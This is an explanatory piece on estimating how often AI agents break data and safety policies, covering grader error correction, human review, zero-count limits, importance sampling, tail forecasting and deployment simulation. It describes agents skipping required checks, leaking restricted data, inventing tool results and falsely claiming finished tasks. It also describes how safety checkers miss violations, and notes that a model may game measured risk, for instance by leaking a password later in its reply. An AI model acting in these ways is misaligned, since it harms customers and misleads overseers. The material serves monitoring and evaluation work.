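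Of those 143 actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. The researchers then added the rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions. Miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. Claude Code's sensitivity on its 24 actions rose from 33% to 92%. A deployer that measured a checker's sensitivity on requests that state the rules, then applied that figure to requests that don't, would therefore greatly underestimate its violations.

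The checkers weren't consistent either. Three runs on the same 24 Claude Code actions, with the same model and no added rules, gave 13, 10 and 16 misses. A stronger model refused to answer any second-stage requests. Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict, so the refusals made misses appear to fall from ten to one. The stronger model also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

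Error rates can change with the agent as well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied what happens when researchers measure a grader's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. In one comparison on exam questions, the corrected estimate ranked the better model as worse, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the error rates separately for each model and treating corrected estimates with caution when s − a, the formula's denominator, is small.

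Anthropic's classifier has a large denominator, 0.826, but when violations are rare, a small change in the false-positive rate can still distort the estimate. Suppose a new version of the agent commits violations as often as the old one but phrases its commands differently, which raises the false-positive rate from 0.40% to 0.42%. An analyst who still used 0.40% would report that violations had more than tripled, from 0.01% to 0.034%.

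No correction can help if the grader raises no flags. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026, *Catching One in Five*) used simulated conversations to study an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With f = 0, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or less whatever the true rate is.

The check's language model had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the scoring scheme had no category for faults such as a wrong basket, so the model filed nearly all of those under "brand voice", and the final pass or fail depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. These were faults in taking orders, not breaches of data policy, but a company whose grader reports no violations should still plant some and check whether the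 final output flags them before trusting that result.

### Adding human review

People can remove false alarms by reading the flagged cases. In the example of a million calls, suppose reviewers read all 4,083 flags and correctly confirm 83 violations. The uncertain false-positive rate then no longer matters. But 17 violations remain among the 995,917 calls that the classifier didn't flag, and the reviewers don't know how many it missed.

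Reviewers can estimate how many violations the detector missed by reading a random sample of unflagged calls. A sample of 10,000 would probably contain no violations. When n randomly chosen cases contain none, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/n. Here that is 0.03%, or about 300 of the unflagged calls. The total is then between 83 and about 380 per million, or 0.008% to 0.038%. This range is far narrower than the one from the correction formula, but it requires reading about 14,000 calls in all.

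If the sample contains a violation, that one case represents about 100 unflagged calls and more than doubles the total. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used such weights to check a classifier that judged whether a coding agent's built-in controls could enforce the security rules in its instruction files. The classifier put the enforceable share at 16.6%. Two people labelled 60 rules from each of the classifier's three groups. Each label represented about 63 rules in the largest group and 2.4 in the smallest. Their labels supported a much lower share.

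Prediction-powered inference combines the grader's labels on all the traffic with human labels on a random sample. In its simplest form,

estimate = flag rate in all traffic − (flag rate in sample − violation rate in sample)

The term in brackets measures how far the grader overcounts. Suppose a grader flags 3% of all the boiler company's sessions. Reviewers read a random sample of 2,000 sessions. The grader flagged 70 of these (3.5%), and the reviewers judge 28 (1.4%) to be violations. The estimated violation rate is 3% − (3.5% − 1.4%) = 0.9%. This is lower than the reviewers' 1.4% because, by chance, the grader flagged a larger share of the sample than of all sessions.

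The simple form relies too heavily on a poor grader. A tuned version starts from the human labels and adjusts them by only a fraction λ of the difference in flag rates:

estimate = violation rate in sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in sample)

If 24 of the 28 violations were among the flagged sessions, the best λ is about 0.34, and the estimate is 1.4% − 0.34 × 0.5% ≈ 1.23%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large random samples, even the simple form varies less by chance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate. They also show that for yes-or-no labels, the best λ makes the tuned version as precise as any method can be with the same data.

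When violations are very rare, even the best use of the grader's labels may add little. We put Anthropic's error rates, the assumed prevalence of 0.01% and a random sample of 10,000 human labels into Chen and colleagues' formulas. The typical chance error is 0.063 percentage points for the simple form, compared with 0.010 for human labels alone. The tuned version does only about 1% better than human labels alone, because it gives the flags a weight (λ) of just 0.02. In that situation, flags are more useful for deciding which calls people should read.

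Lee and colleagues reach a similar result by a different method. They work out when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels to estimate the rate directly. With Anthropic's error rates, their condition holds only if more than about 0.7% of calls are violations. None of the seven language models they tested as graders met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers.

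Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction in the common situation where violations are more frequent in the human-labelled cases than in the traffic, as they would be if a company took its labelled cases from a stress suite. Prediction-powered inference is then biased, but the Rogan-Gladen estimate is not, provided the grader catches the same share of violations in the labelled cases as in the traffic. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this condition often fails for agents, so it is safer for the company to label a random sample of its own traffic.

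### Violations that the transcript can't reveal

Human review helps only if reviewers can recognise a violation. Wu and Gong designed their PhantomPolicy test suite, published in April 2026, around cases in which the transcript doesn't contain the facts needed to do so, such as the case of the restricted file in the onboarding folder.

Five models each attempted 60 risky cases, and human reviewers who knew the hidden facts found violations in 286 of the 300 traces (records of what the agent did). The researchers then put the company's general rules in the prompt, while still withholding facts such as which file was restricted. Violations fell to 122 of 300, but the effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still committed violations in 25% of risky cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%. These models are no longer current, and all of the rates come from a stress suite.

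Wu and Gong also ran two kinds of detector on the traces from the first experiment, which included both safe and risky cases. Content inspection searched the visible text for signs such as sums of money and the word "salary". The other detector, Sentinel, applied each proposed action to a copy of the organisation's records of people, files and permissions, then checked whether the result broke a rule.

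| Detector | Violations caught, of 304 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content inspection | 122 (40%) | 5 | 96% |
| Check against records | 267 (88%) | 5 | 98% |

The content detector was simple, and commercial products may do better, but no detector could tell from the text alone that an ordinary-looking address belongs to a lawyer whose contract has ended. Sentinel had complete records, which the researchers had written themselves. In one experiment, they deleted half of the people, files and other entries at random, and the share of violations Sentinel caught fell from 100% to an average of 52%. Real companies' records are also likely to have gaps, such as unlabelled files.

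Both detectors would be much less precise on ordinary traffic, because about half of the test traces contained a violation. Five false alarms in roughly 295 harmless traces is a false-positive rate of 1.7%. If only 1 trace in 10,000 contained a violation, about one in 200 of Sentinel's flags would be correct.

The statistical corrections also miss violations that depend on facts outside the transcript. Suppose there are 100 violations in a million calls, and 60 of them depend on facts that appear only in the company's records. If the grader and the human reviewers have only the transcripts, both will label those 60 as harmless. Reviewing more transcripts would then make the estimate more precise, but it would settle near 40 instead of 100. Reviewers therefore need the company's audit log and records as well as the transcript.

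### The right outcome without the check

An agent can also skip a required check and do no harm. Suppose someone emails the boiler company, claims to be a customer and asks for a copy of their service history. The agent sends it without verifying who they are. If the claim is true, the data went to the right person, and a reviewer who looked only at the outcome would see nothing wrong.

*Near-Miss*, an IBM Research paper by Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), measures how often AI agents in a simulated airline's customer service reach the correct result without making a required check. In one case, a customer asks to cancel a booking and says they made it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. Among runs in which the agent changed a record, 8% to 17% reached the correct result with a required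 check missing, depending on the model.

To find these cases, the researchers turned the written policy into code that checks whether each change is allowed. The code shows which facts the agent needed, such as the booking date. The detector then searches the earlier steps for any tool call that would have supplied those facts, and it doesn't accept the customer's statements as a substitute.

This detector also makes mistakes. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs from two agents by hand and found near-misses in 7% of each agent's runs. The detector matched those labels exactly when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its search code. When GPT-5.1-Codex wrote the code, the detector flagged 17% of one agent's runs and 20% of the other's, and most of those flags were wrong. Reporting these raw rates would have more than doubled the apparent rate of near-misses.

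Whether a near-miss is a violation depends on the wording of the policy. The agent broke the boiler company's rule if the rule is "verify identity before sending personal data", but not if it is "send personal data only to the customer". Either way, a deployer can count skipped checks separately, which is useful because they are more common than the harm they could cause. For example, if the agent skips the check in 10% of requests and one sender in 1,000 is lying, it will send data to an impostor about once in 10,000 requests, assuming the two are unrelated. The company could measure the 10% from a few hundred requests, long before it saw an impostor succeed. The share of senders who lie would rise if people learned that the agent doesn't check.

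### When reviewers disagree

All of these methods treat the human label as correct, and Lee and colleagues state that they assume any disagreement is absent or already settled. But human annotators can miss defects. Zhang and colleagues asked two annotators to label 80 conversations independently. The annotators agreed on 72, or 90%, but because most conversations had no defect, they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One annotator found 15 defects and the other found nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect.

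Fatigue probably makes reviewers miss more violations. In Anthropic's study, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers didn't know they were meant to catch these commands. A company can measure its reviewers' sensitivity by mixing known violations into the cases they read.

Reviewers who mistake harmless calls for violations can distort an estimate even more. If they do this for one harmless call in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged calls will contain about ten false violations. Scaled up to the full million calls, those ten become about 1,000, compared with 17 real ones. A second person should therefore check every violation found in the unflagged sample.

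Other disagreements arise because the policy can be read in more than one way. Suppose the boiler company's rule is to share customers' details only with staff who need them, and the agent emails a customer's phone number to two engineers when only one is due to visit. One reviewer calls this a violation, while another considers it sensible in case the scheduled engineer is ill. Neither has overlooked anything, so rereading the email won't settle the disagreement.

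Test designers can leave such cases out, and Wu and Gong kept a case only if at least two of three annotators agreed on points including whether it was a violation. A deployer measuring real traffic can't exclude sessions just because they are hard to judge. It can ask the policy's owner to decide, then record the decision and apply it to every similar case. Until then, it can report a range. If all the reviewers agree that 60 of the 83 confirmed flags are violations but disagree about the other 23, the flagged calls contain between 60 and 83 violations, depending on how strictly the deployer reads its policy.

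## Counting events too rare for an ordinary sample

Even reviewers who never mislabel a session may read thousands of sessions and find no violations. This result limits how high the rate could plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### When the count is zero

Suppose staff at the boiler company read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no violations. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random sessions are all clean is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

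(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 3,000 clean sessions, the limit is 0.1%.

This "rule of three" is well known in medicine. In the 1990s, some surgeons reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that the risk could still be as high as 3/n, and recommended the rule for samples of more than 30. The rule can be adapted to other confidence levels (*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*). Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 raises the confidence to 99% and the limit to about 4.6/n.

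An exact 95% binomial interval works for any count, including zero. Its upper limit is the rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing the observed number of violations or fewer, and its lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing that number or more. When the count is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a guide from a statistics software company, explains that this interval gives 97.5% confidence instead of 95%, because the true rate can't be below zero. For the 3,000 clean sessions, software may therefore show a limit of 0.12% instead of 0.1%.

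Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, applied the same arithmetic to a sample of about 100,000 conversations that they replayed with OpenAI's models. They correctly state that an event with a true rate of roughly 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in such a sample, since 1 − (1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 0.95. If the event never appears, the 95% upper limit on its rate is therefore 3/100,000, or 0.003%.

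Seeing an event once is much easier than measuring its rate, as the exact intervals show.

| Events in 100,000 samples | Simple estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.0037% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.00003% to 0.0056% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.0006% to 0.0088% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.0048% to 0.018% |

With three events, the upper limit is still 14 times the lower one. An event with a true rate of 0.001%, the lowest that Sheahan and Carroll say they could estimate, would be missing from 37% of samples this size.

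Finding no violations in a sample is also weaker evidence if the search could have missed some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for side effects, how many patients it included and for how long. If a grader catches 83% of violations, for example, the upper limit on the true rate rises from 3/n to 3/(0.83n), or about 3.6/n.

Drug regulators face a similar choice of evidence when a side effect never appeared in trials and doctors report it only after the medicine goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance is to estimate the side effect's frequency with the rule of three and not to use rates of spontaneous reports. The rule can overstate the frequency, since a small trial gives a high upper limit even for a very rare side effect.

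Exaggerated limits can lead to bad decisions if people use them as estimates. Suppose the office agent used a new calendar tool in 300 sessions without a violation, and its email tool in 100,000 sessions with 200 violations. The upper limit for the calendar tool is 1%, while the email tool's measured rate is 0.2%. A manager who ranked the tools by these figures would repair the calendar tool first, even though it had no recorded violations.

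*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this argument in general terms and recommends a Bayesian estimate, which combines the new data with prior knowledge. If an earlier version of the agent committed about one violation per 50,000 sessions, the company could weight that history as 50,000 sessions and add the 3,000 clean ones. The estimated rate would be 1/53,000 (about 0.002%), with a 95% upper limit of 3/53,000 (about 0.006%). That limit is far below 0.1%, but nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming that the new version behaves like the old one.

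### 720 attempts or 72 scenarios

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. In Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode, none of the 720 attacks succeeded, but these were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all 720 attacks were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, nine of them would add no information, and the limit would be 3/72, or about 4%.

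The 0.4% is a fair limit on the average success rate of these 72 attacks, because running each one ten times shows how the agent responds to it, whereas the 4% covers the wider set of attacks that Trajectory Labs might have written, if we treat its 72 as a random sample of them. Some unwritten attack might succeed every time, and repeating the existing ones wouldn't reveal it.

Statisticians describe cases between these extremes with an effective sample size. For 72 scenarios run ten times each, it is

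720 / (1 + 9ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. If ρ were 0.3, the 720 attempts would be worth about 195 independent ones, and the limit would be about 1.5%. A test without a single success can't show what ρ is. The attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol could, because 5.83% of 720 is 42 successes. They may have come from 42 scenarios that succeeded once each, or from as few as five that succeeded almost every time.

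Deployers can avoid the problem by sampling sessions at random from all their traffic. If the boiler company draws its 3,000 sessions this way and all are clean, the 0.1% limit holds for that traffic even if violations cluster in a few people's work. If it instead picks 30 employees and reads 100 sessions from each, 3,000 clean sessions might show only that the rate is below about 10%, because one in ten of the unsampled employees could have a habit that causes a violation every time.

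### Reading more where violations are likely

Reviewers of a simple random sample spend most of their time on sessions without violations. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups and reviews a larger share of the groups that are likely to contain violations. To correct for the uneven sampling, analysts weight each violation by the inverse of its session's chance of selection. If reviewers read one session in ten from a group, each violation they find there counts as ten.

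Suppose a deployment has 1,000,000 sessions and a grader flags 5,000 of them. Reviewers read 500 flagged sessions and find 50 violations. They also read 2,000 unflagged sessions and find none.

| Group | Sessions | Reviewed | Weight | Violations found | Estimated total | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 50 | 500 | 625 |
| Unflagged | 995,000 | 2,000 | 497.5 | 0 | 0 | 1,490 |
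| All | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | – | 50 | 500 (0.05%) | 2,115 (0.21%) |

The estimate is 0.05%, but the rate could be about four times as high. More than 90% of the gap between the estimate and the upper limit comes from the unflagged sessions, where the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

Reading the other 4,500 flagged sessions would therefore establish the number of violations among flagged sessions, but would lower the overall limit only to about 0.20%. If reviewers instead read another 6,000 unflagged sessions and still found no violations, the limit would fall to 0.10%.

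The company could narrow the estimate further by using its audit log. Suppose it is counting disclosures of customer records, and the log shows that the agent opened no such records in 900,000 of the unflagged sessions. Only if the log is complete can the company rule out disclosures in those sessions. If it then drew the 2,000 reviewed sessions from the other 95,000, the unflagged group could contain at most about 143 disclosures, and the overall limit would be 0.08%.

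*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that dividing traffic into many groups and then combining their rule-of-three limits makes the result too pessimistic. Suppose the 2,000 clean sessions came from ten departments, with 200 from each. Each department's limit would be 3/200, or 1.5%, so the average would also be 1.5%, ten times the 0.15% limit from the pooled sample. The average is too high because it assumes that every department's true rate is at its upper limit at the same time.

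Importance sampling takes the same idea further by giving each session its own chance of selection, such as one based on the grader's score. A violation in a session with a 20% chance counts as five, and one in a session with a 0.1% chance counts as 1,000. Every session needs some chance of selection, because if the company never reads sessions below a certain score, weighting can't account for any violations in them.

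### Making rare outputs common

Before release, a developer has no traffic to sample for rare violations. It can generate replies with the model, but *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people use these models so much that behaviour never seen in development is likely to become prominent after release. Importance sampling can help here too, if the developer generates inputs or outputs that make the violation more likely and then weights the results to correct for this.

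In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often random text of a given type would make a small model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They used more than four billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

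Their importance sampling methods drew inputs from an altered distribution that favored inputs more likely to produce the token. They then weighted each success by p/q, where p is the input's probability under the original distribution and q its probability under the altered one. Activation extrapolation didn't require finding an input that produced the token. It fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimated how often those values would reach the level needed to produce it. Both approaches were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

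Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to outputs. They estimated the chance that a model would answer a given request harmfully by creating an unsafe version of the model. They did this with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal values to push it towards harmful answers. They then sampled k replies from the unsafe version and calculated

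estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of writing that reply, and q(x) is the unsafe version's.

Suppose a certain email leaks a customer's details, and the boiler company's agent writes it once in 100,000 replies, while the steered version writes it once in 100. Each appearance in the steered version's replies gets a weight of 0.00001/0.01 = 0.001. In 1,000 of those replies, the email would appear about ten times, giving an estimate of 10 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00001. This matches the original agent's rate, although that agent would probably not write the email even once in 1,000 replies.

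On open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also showed that testing each request only once can miss many harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely reply, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

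Small changes in wording had large effects. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the same model's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million, but it was 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings that kept the meaning. A precise estimate for one wording therefore poorly predicts how the agent will treat that kind of request from many users, so a sample needs many wordings as well as many replies.

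The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful reply the original can. Angell and colleagues ensured this by blending the two or by switching back to the original partway through a reply. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which companies that rent a model from a provider don't have.

They tested only single replies. Their formula for longer conversations multiplies the ratio p/q across the turns, but these products would vary widely between agent sessions. If each of 20 tool calls had a ratio between one half and two, a session's weight could range from about one millionth to about one million, and one or two sessions could determine the whole estimate.

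Another approach is to estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose a test agent opens a restricted file in 1 session in 100, drafts an email quoting it to an outsider in 1 in 100 of those, and sends 1 in 10 of the drafts. The probability of a violation is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. A developer could run 1,000 sessions and save the ten or so in which the agent opened the file. The developer could then restart 1,000 copies from those points, save the ten or so that produced a draft, and restart another 1,000 copies from there. About 100 of these would send the email. These 3,000 runs provide an estimate of each factor, whereas 3,000 ordinary sessions would have a 97% chance of containing no violation. However, the later copies all descend from about ten sessions, so the estimate is less precise than the number of runs suggests.

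*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method within a single answer. It periodically shifts computation to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. The estimate is unbiased, and the method doesn't require building an unsafe model first.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models write excessively long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. Its staged method needs only a model's replies, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the researchers made the prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, and they caution that the probabilities are not "estimates of deployment prevalence". A company could use these probabilities to compare models, but it would need to sample its own requests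 to estimate its own rate.

These methods can still return zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that Wu and Hilton's importance sampling often failed to find any input that triggered the rarest tokens, while their main extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own staged method was usually more accurate when errors in either direction counted about equally, but the extrapolation method could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily. Extrapolation might therefore be a reasonable choice for a developer deciding whether an agent is safe to release, but perhaps not for a company deciding which of many possible faults to investigate.

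### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

Most of these methods work only if the violation occurs, at least in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead forecast failures from a small set of queries that may not have caused any. They describe Wu and Hilton's work as the closest to their own.

By sending a query many times, researchers can estimate the probability that a reply to it contains a violation, which Jones and colleagues call the query's elicitation probability. Even if 900 queries cause no violations when sent once each, some may have elicitation probabilities of one in 1,000 and others of one in a million. The increases from one query to the next among the highest of these probabilities can help researchers estimate how high they would go in a larger set.

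The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5, and 50% has a score of 0.4. The conversion spreads out small probabilities that would otherwise be crowded together near zero.

Jones and colleagues then rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It shows that under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three patterns. They assume the one called Gumbel, for which the share S of queries above a high score roughly satisfies

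log S = a × score + b

The forecast uses a straight line fitted to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended to rarer queries. In a test set of 900, the highest score belongs to roughly the top 1/900 of queries. The forecast for the highest score among 90,000 queries is the score at which the line reaches S = 1/90,000, meaning that about one query in 90,000 would score at least that high.

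The following table gives an invented example in which the line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Highest score on the line | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 900 (test set) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 9,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 90,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 900,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

A developer that sent each of the 900 queries once would probably see no violations. According to the forecast, a set of 90,000 queries may include one that causes a violation about once in every 15 attempts.

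Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models that are no longer current. For the misuse tests, another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. In most of the tests, they measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without repeated sampling. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close.

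The method's average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. It underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

An incidence rate depends on more than the worst query, and Jones and colleagues also forecast how many queries would have an elicitation probability above a threshold. For misuse, where they used the probability of a keyword in the harmful sentence, their forecasts were off by an average factor of about six. The factor was about 11 in another experiment, which used ordinary instructions for assistants in fields such as sales or medicine and tested whether the model chose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. Either error would be too large for comparing two similar agents, but might be acceptable for deciding whether to expect a violation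 once a week or once a decade.

The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. At the boiler company, a random sample of last month's requests might satisfy this assumption until staff find new uses for the agent. Attackers are more likely to violate the assumption because they adapt their queries to the agent's responses. Jones and colleagues also simulated deployments no more than about 1,000 times the size of the test set, while a provider might want to use a few thousand requests to forecast the agent's behavior over billions.

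Forecasts can be wrong even when they are based on random samples from the same traffic. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low.

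They identify two causes of forecast error. The highest scores may follow a curve instead of a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The test set may also lack a rare kind of query that appears in the deployment set, which makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract a password. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one.

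The same could happen to the boiler company. If one request in 10,000 asks for a complete customer history for a legal dispute, a sample of 900 requests has a 91% chance of including none, but about nine will occur among 90,000. The company can learn little about what the agent would disclose in those nine from its scores on requests to book an engineer. It could add known kinds of rare request to its test set and weight them by their share of traffic, but it can't do that for a kind nobody has thought of.

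Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60, and lowered the worst-case risk. On the WildChat prompts, a version of the training that changed the model very little reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model may learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for instance by leaking a password later in its reply.

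Better measurement of each query's risk may also help. Angell and colleagues reliably forecast the worst risk among unseen queries from their importance sampling estimates. That was an easier test, because the unseen set was only a little more than twice the size of the test set and both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

### When a few violations do most of the harm

Even an accurate estimate of the violation rate can be a poor measure of harm, because the rate counts every violation equally. The table gives invented figures for a million sessions at the boiler company, which has 50,000 customers.

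| Violation | Number | People affected each time | People affected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the wrong customer's record | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Emailing a private note to the wrong person | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Posting the customer database publicly | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Posting the database was one of 1,101 violations, but it accounts for 98% of the people affected. If the company halved the number of wrong records opened, its violation rate would fall by 45%, but the number of people affected would fall by only 1%. The number of people affected is a crude measure of harm, since a leaked health note can do more damage than a leaked phone number.

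If the company relied on its own experience, it would probably underestimate the harm. At 1,000 sessions a day, it has a 69% chance of going a year without posting the database. About 400 people would be affected in such a year, compared with a long-run average of nearly 19,000 a year. By the rule of three, a year without a posting shows only that the rate is probably below about eight per million sessions.

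Reporting a separate rate for each severity threshold keeps the wrongly opened records from hiding the posted database. In this example, violations that affect at least one person occur 1,101 times per million sessions, and those that affect at least 1,000 people occur once per million. The thresholds could also come from Anthropic's 0-to-10 severity scale.

Extrapolating from the minor violations to the serious ones would be risky because their causes may differ. An agent that opens the wrong record may have confused two customers with the same surname, while one that posts the database may have been looking for a way to share a large file. More data on confused surnames wouldn't help the company predict how often an agent will post the database. The company can still limit the damage without knowing that rate. If its software stops the agent from exporting more than 100 customer records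 in a session, a single session can expose at most 100 people's records that way instead of 50,000.

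## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A violation rate estimated from a random sample of last month's sessions may no longer apply once the provider replaces the model behind the agent. The new model has no traffic to sample until people use it. But the provider can take a recorded conversation with the old model, cut it off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and check that reply for violations. OpenAI published this method in June 2026 and calls it deployment simulation.

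### From old conversations to a forecast

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues divide the work into five steps. They first pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and call this part the prefix.

Next, the candidate model (the one awaiting release) writes a reply to each prefix. If the chosen message is the fifth in its conversation, the candidate receives the first five messages and the old model's replies to the first four.

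In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any that matter to their list of categories, then freeze the instructions for the graders, which are language models. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for its category. In the fifth step, after release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the share flagged with the forecast.

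If the graders changed between the forecast and the check, the measured rate could change even if the model behaved exactly as predicted. Freezing the graders prevents this but doesn't correct their errors. If a grader flags 20 harmless replies in every 100,000, both the forecast and the measured rate will include those false alarms, so the two can agree closely even if both are too high.

Because the prefixes are a random sample, each situation appears about as often as it does in real use, so the results don't need to be weighted as a stress suite's do. The sample still has to represent the traffic being studied. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left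 out temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, partly for privacy reasons. They also left out conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process. The boiler company's office agent runs through the API, so none of its traffic would have been in the sample.

Of the study's 20 categories, 11 cover disallowed content, such as harassment and unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine mostly cover misaligned actions, such as inventing the results of a tool call or claiming to have finished a task. The study is evidence about how well the method forecasts rare behaviour in chat. It didn't measure violations of data policy as such, so its rates don't show how often agents leak data.

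### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared simulation with Challenging Prompts, the difficult real conversations in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. They looked at nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, which gave 27 cases in which to predict whether a rate would rise or fall.

The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, Simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Small changes are harder to predict, but they also matter less to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

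Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in one category, extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, simulation correctly predicted nine of the ten large changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. The simulated rates for extremism were only about one per 100,000, so simulation's three correct predictions in that category may be partly luck.

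A test can badly underestimate a model's real failure rate when the model passes every prompt. To forecast GPT-5.4's real rates from its Challenging Prompts scores, the researchers fitted a line for each category relating the three earlier models' scores to their real rates. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent crime, and the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

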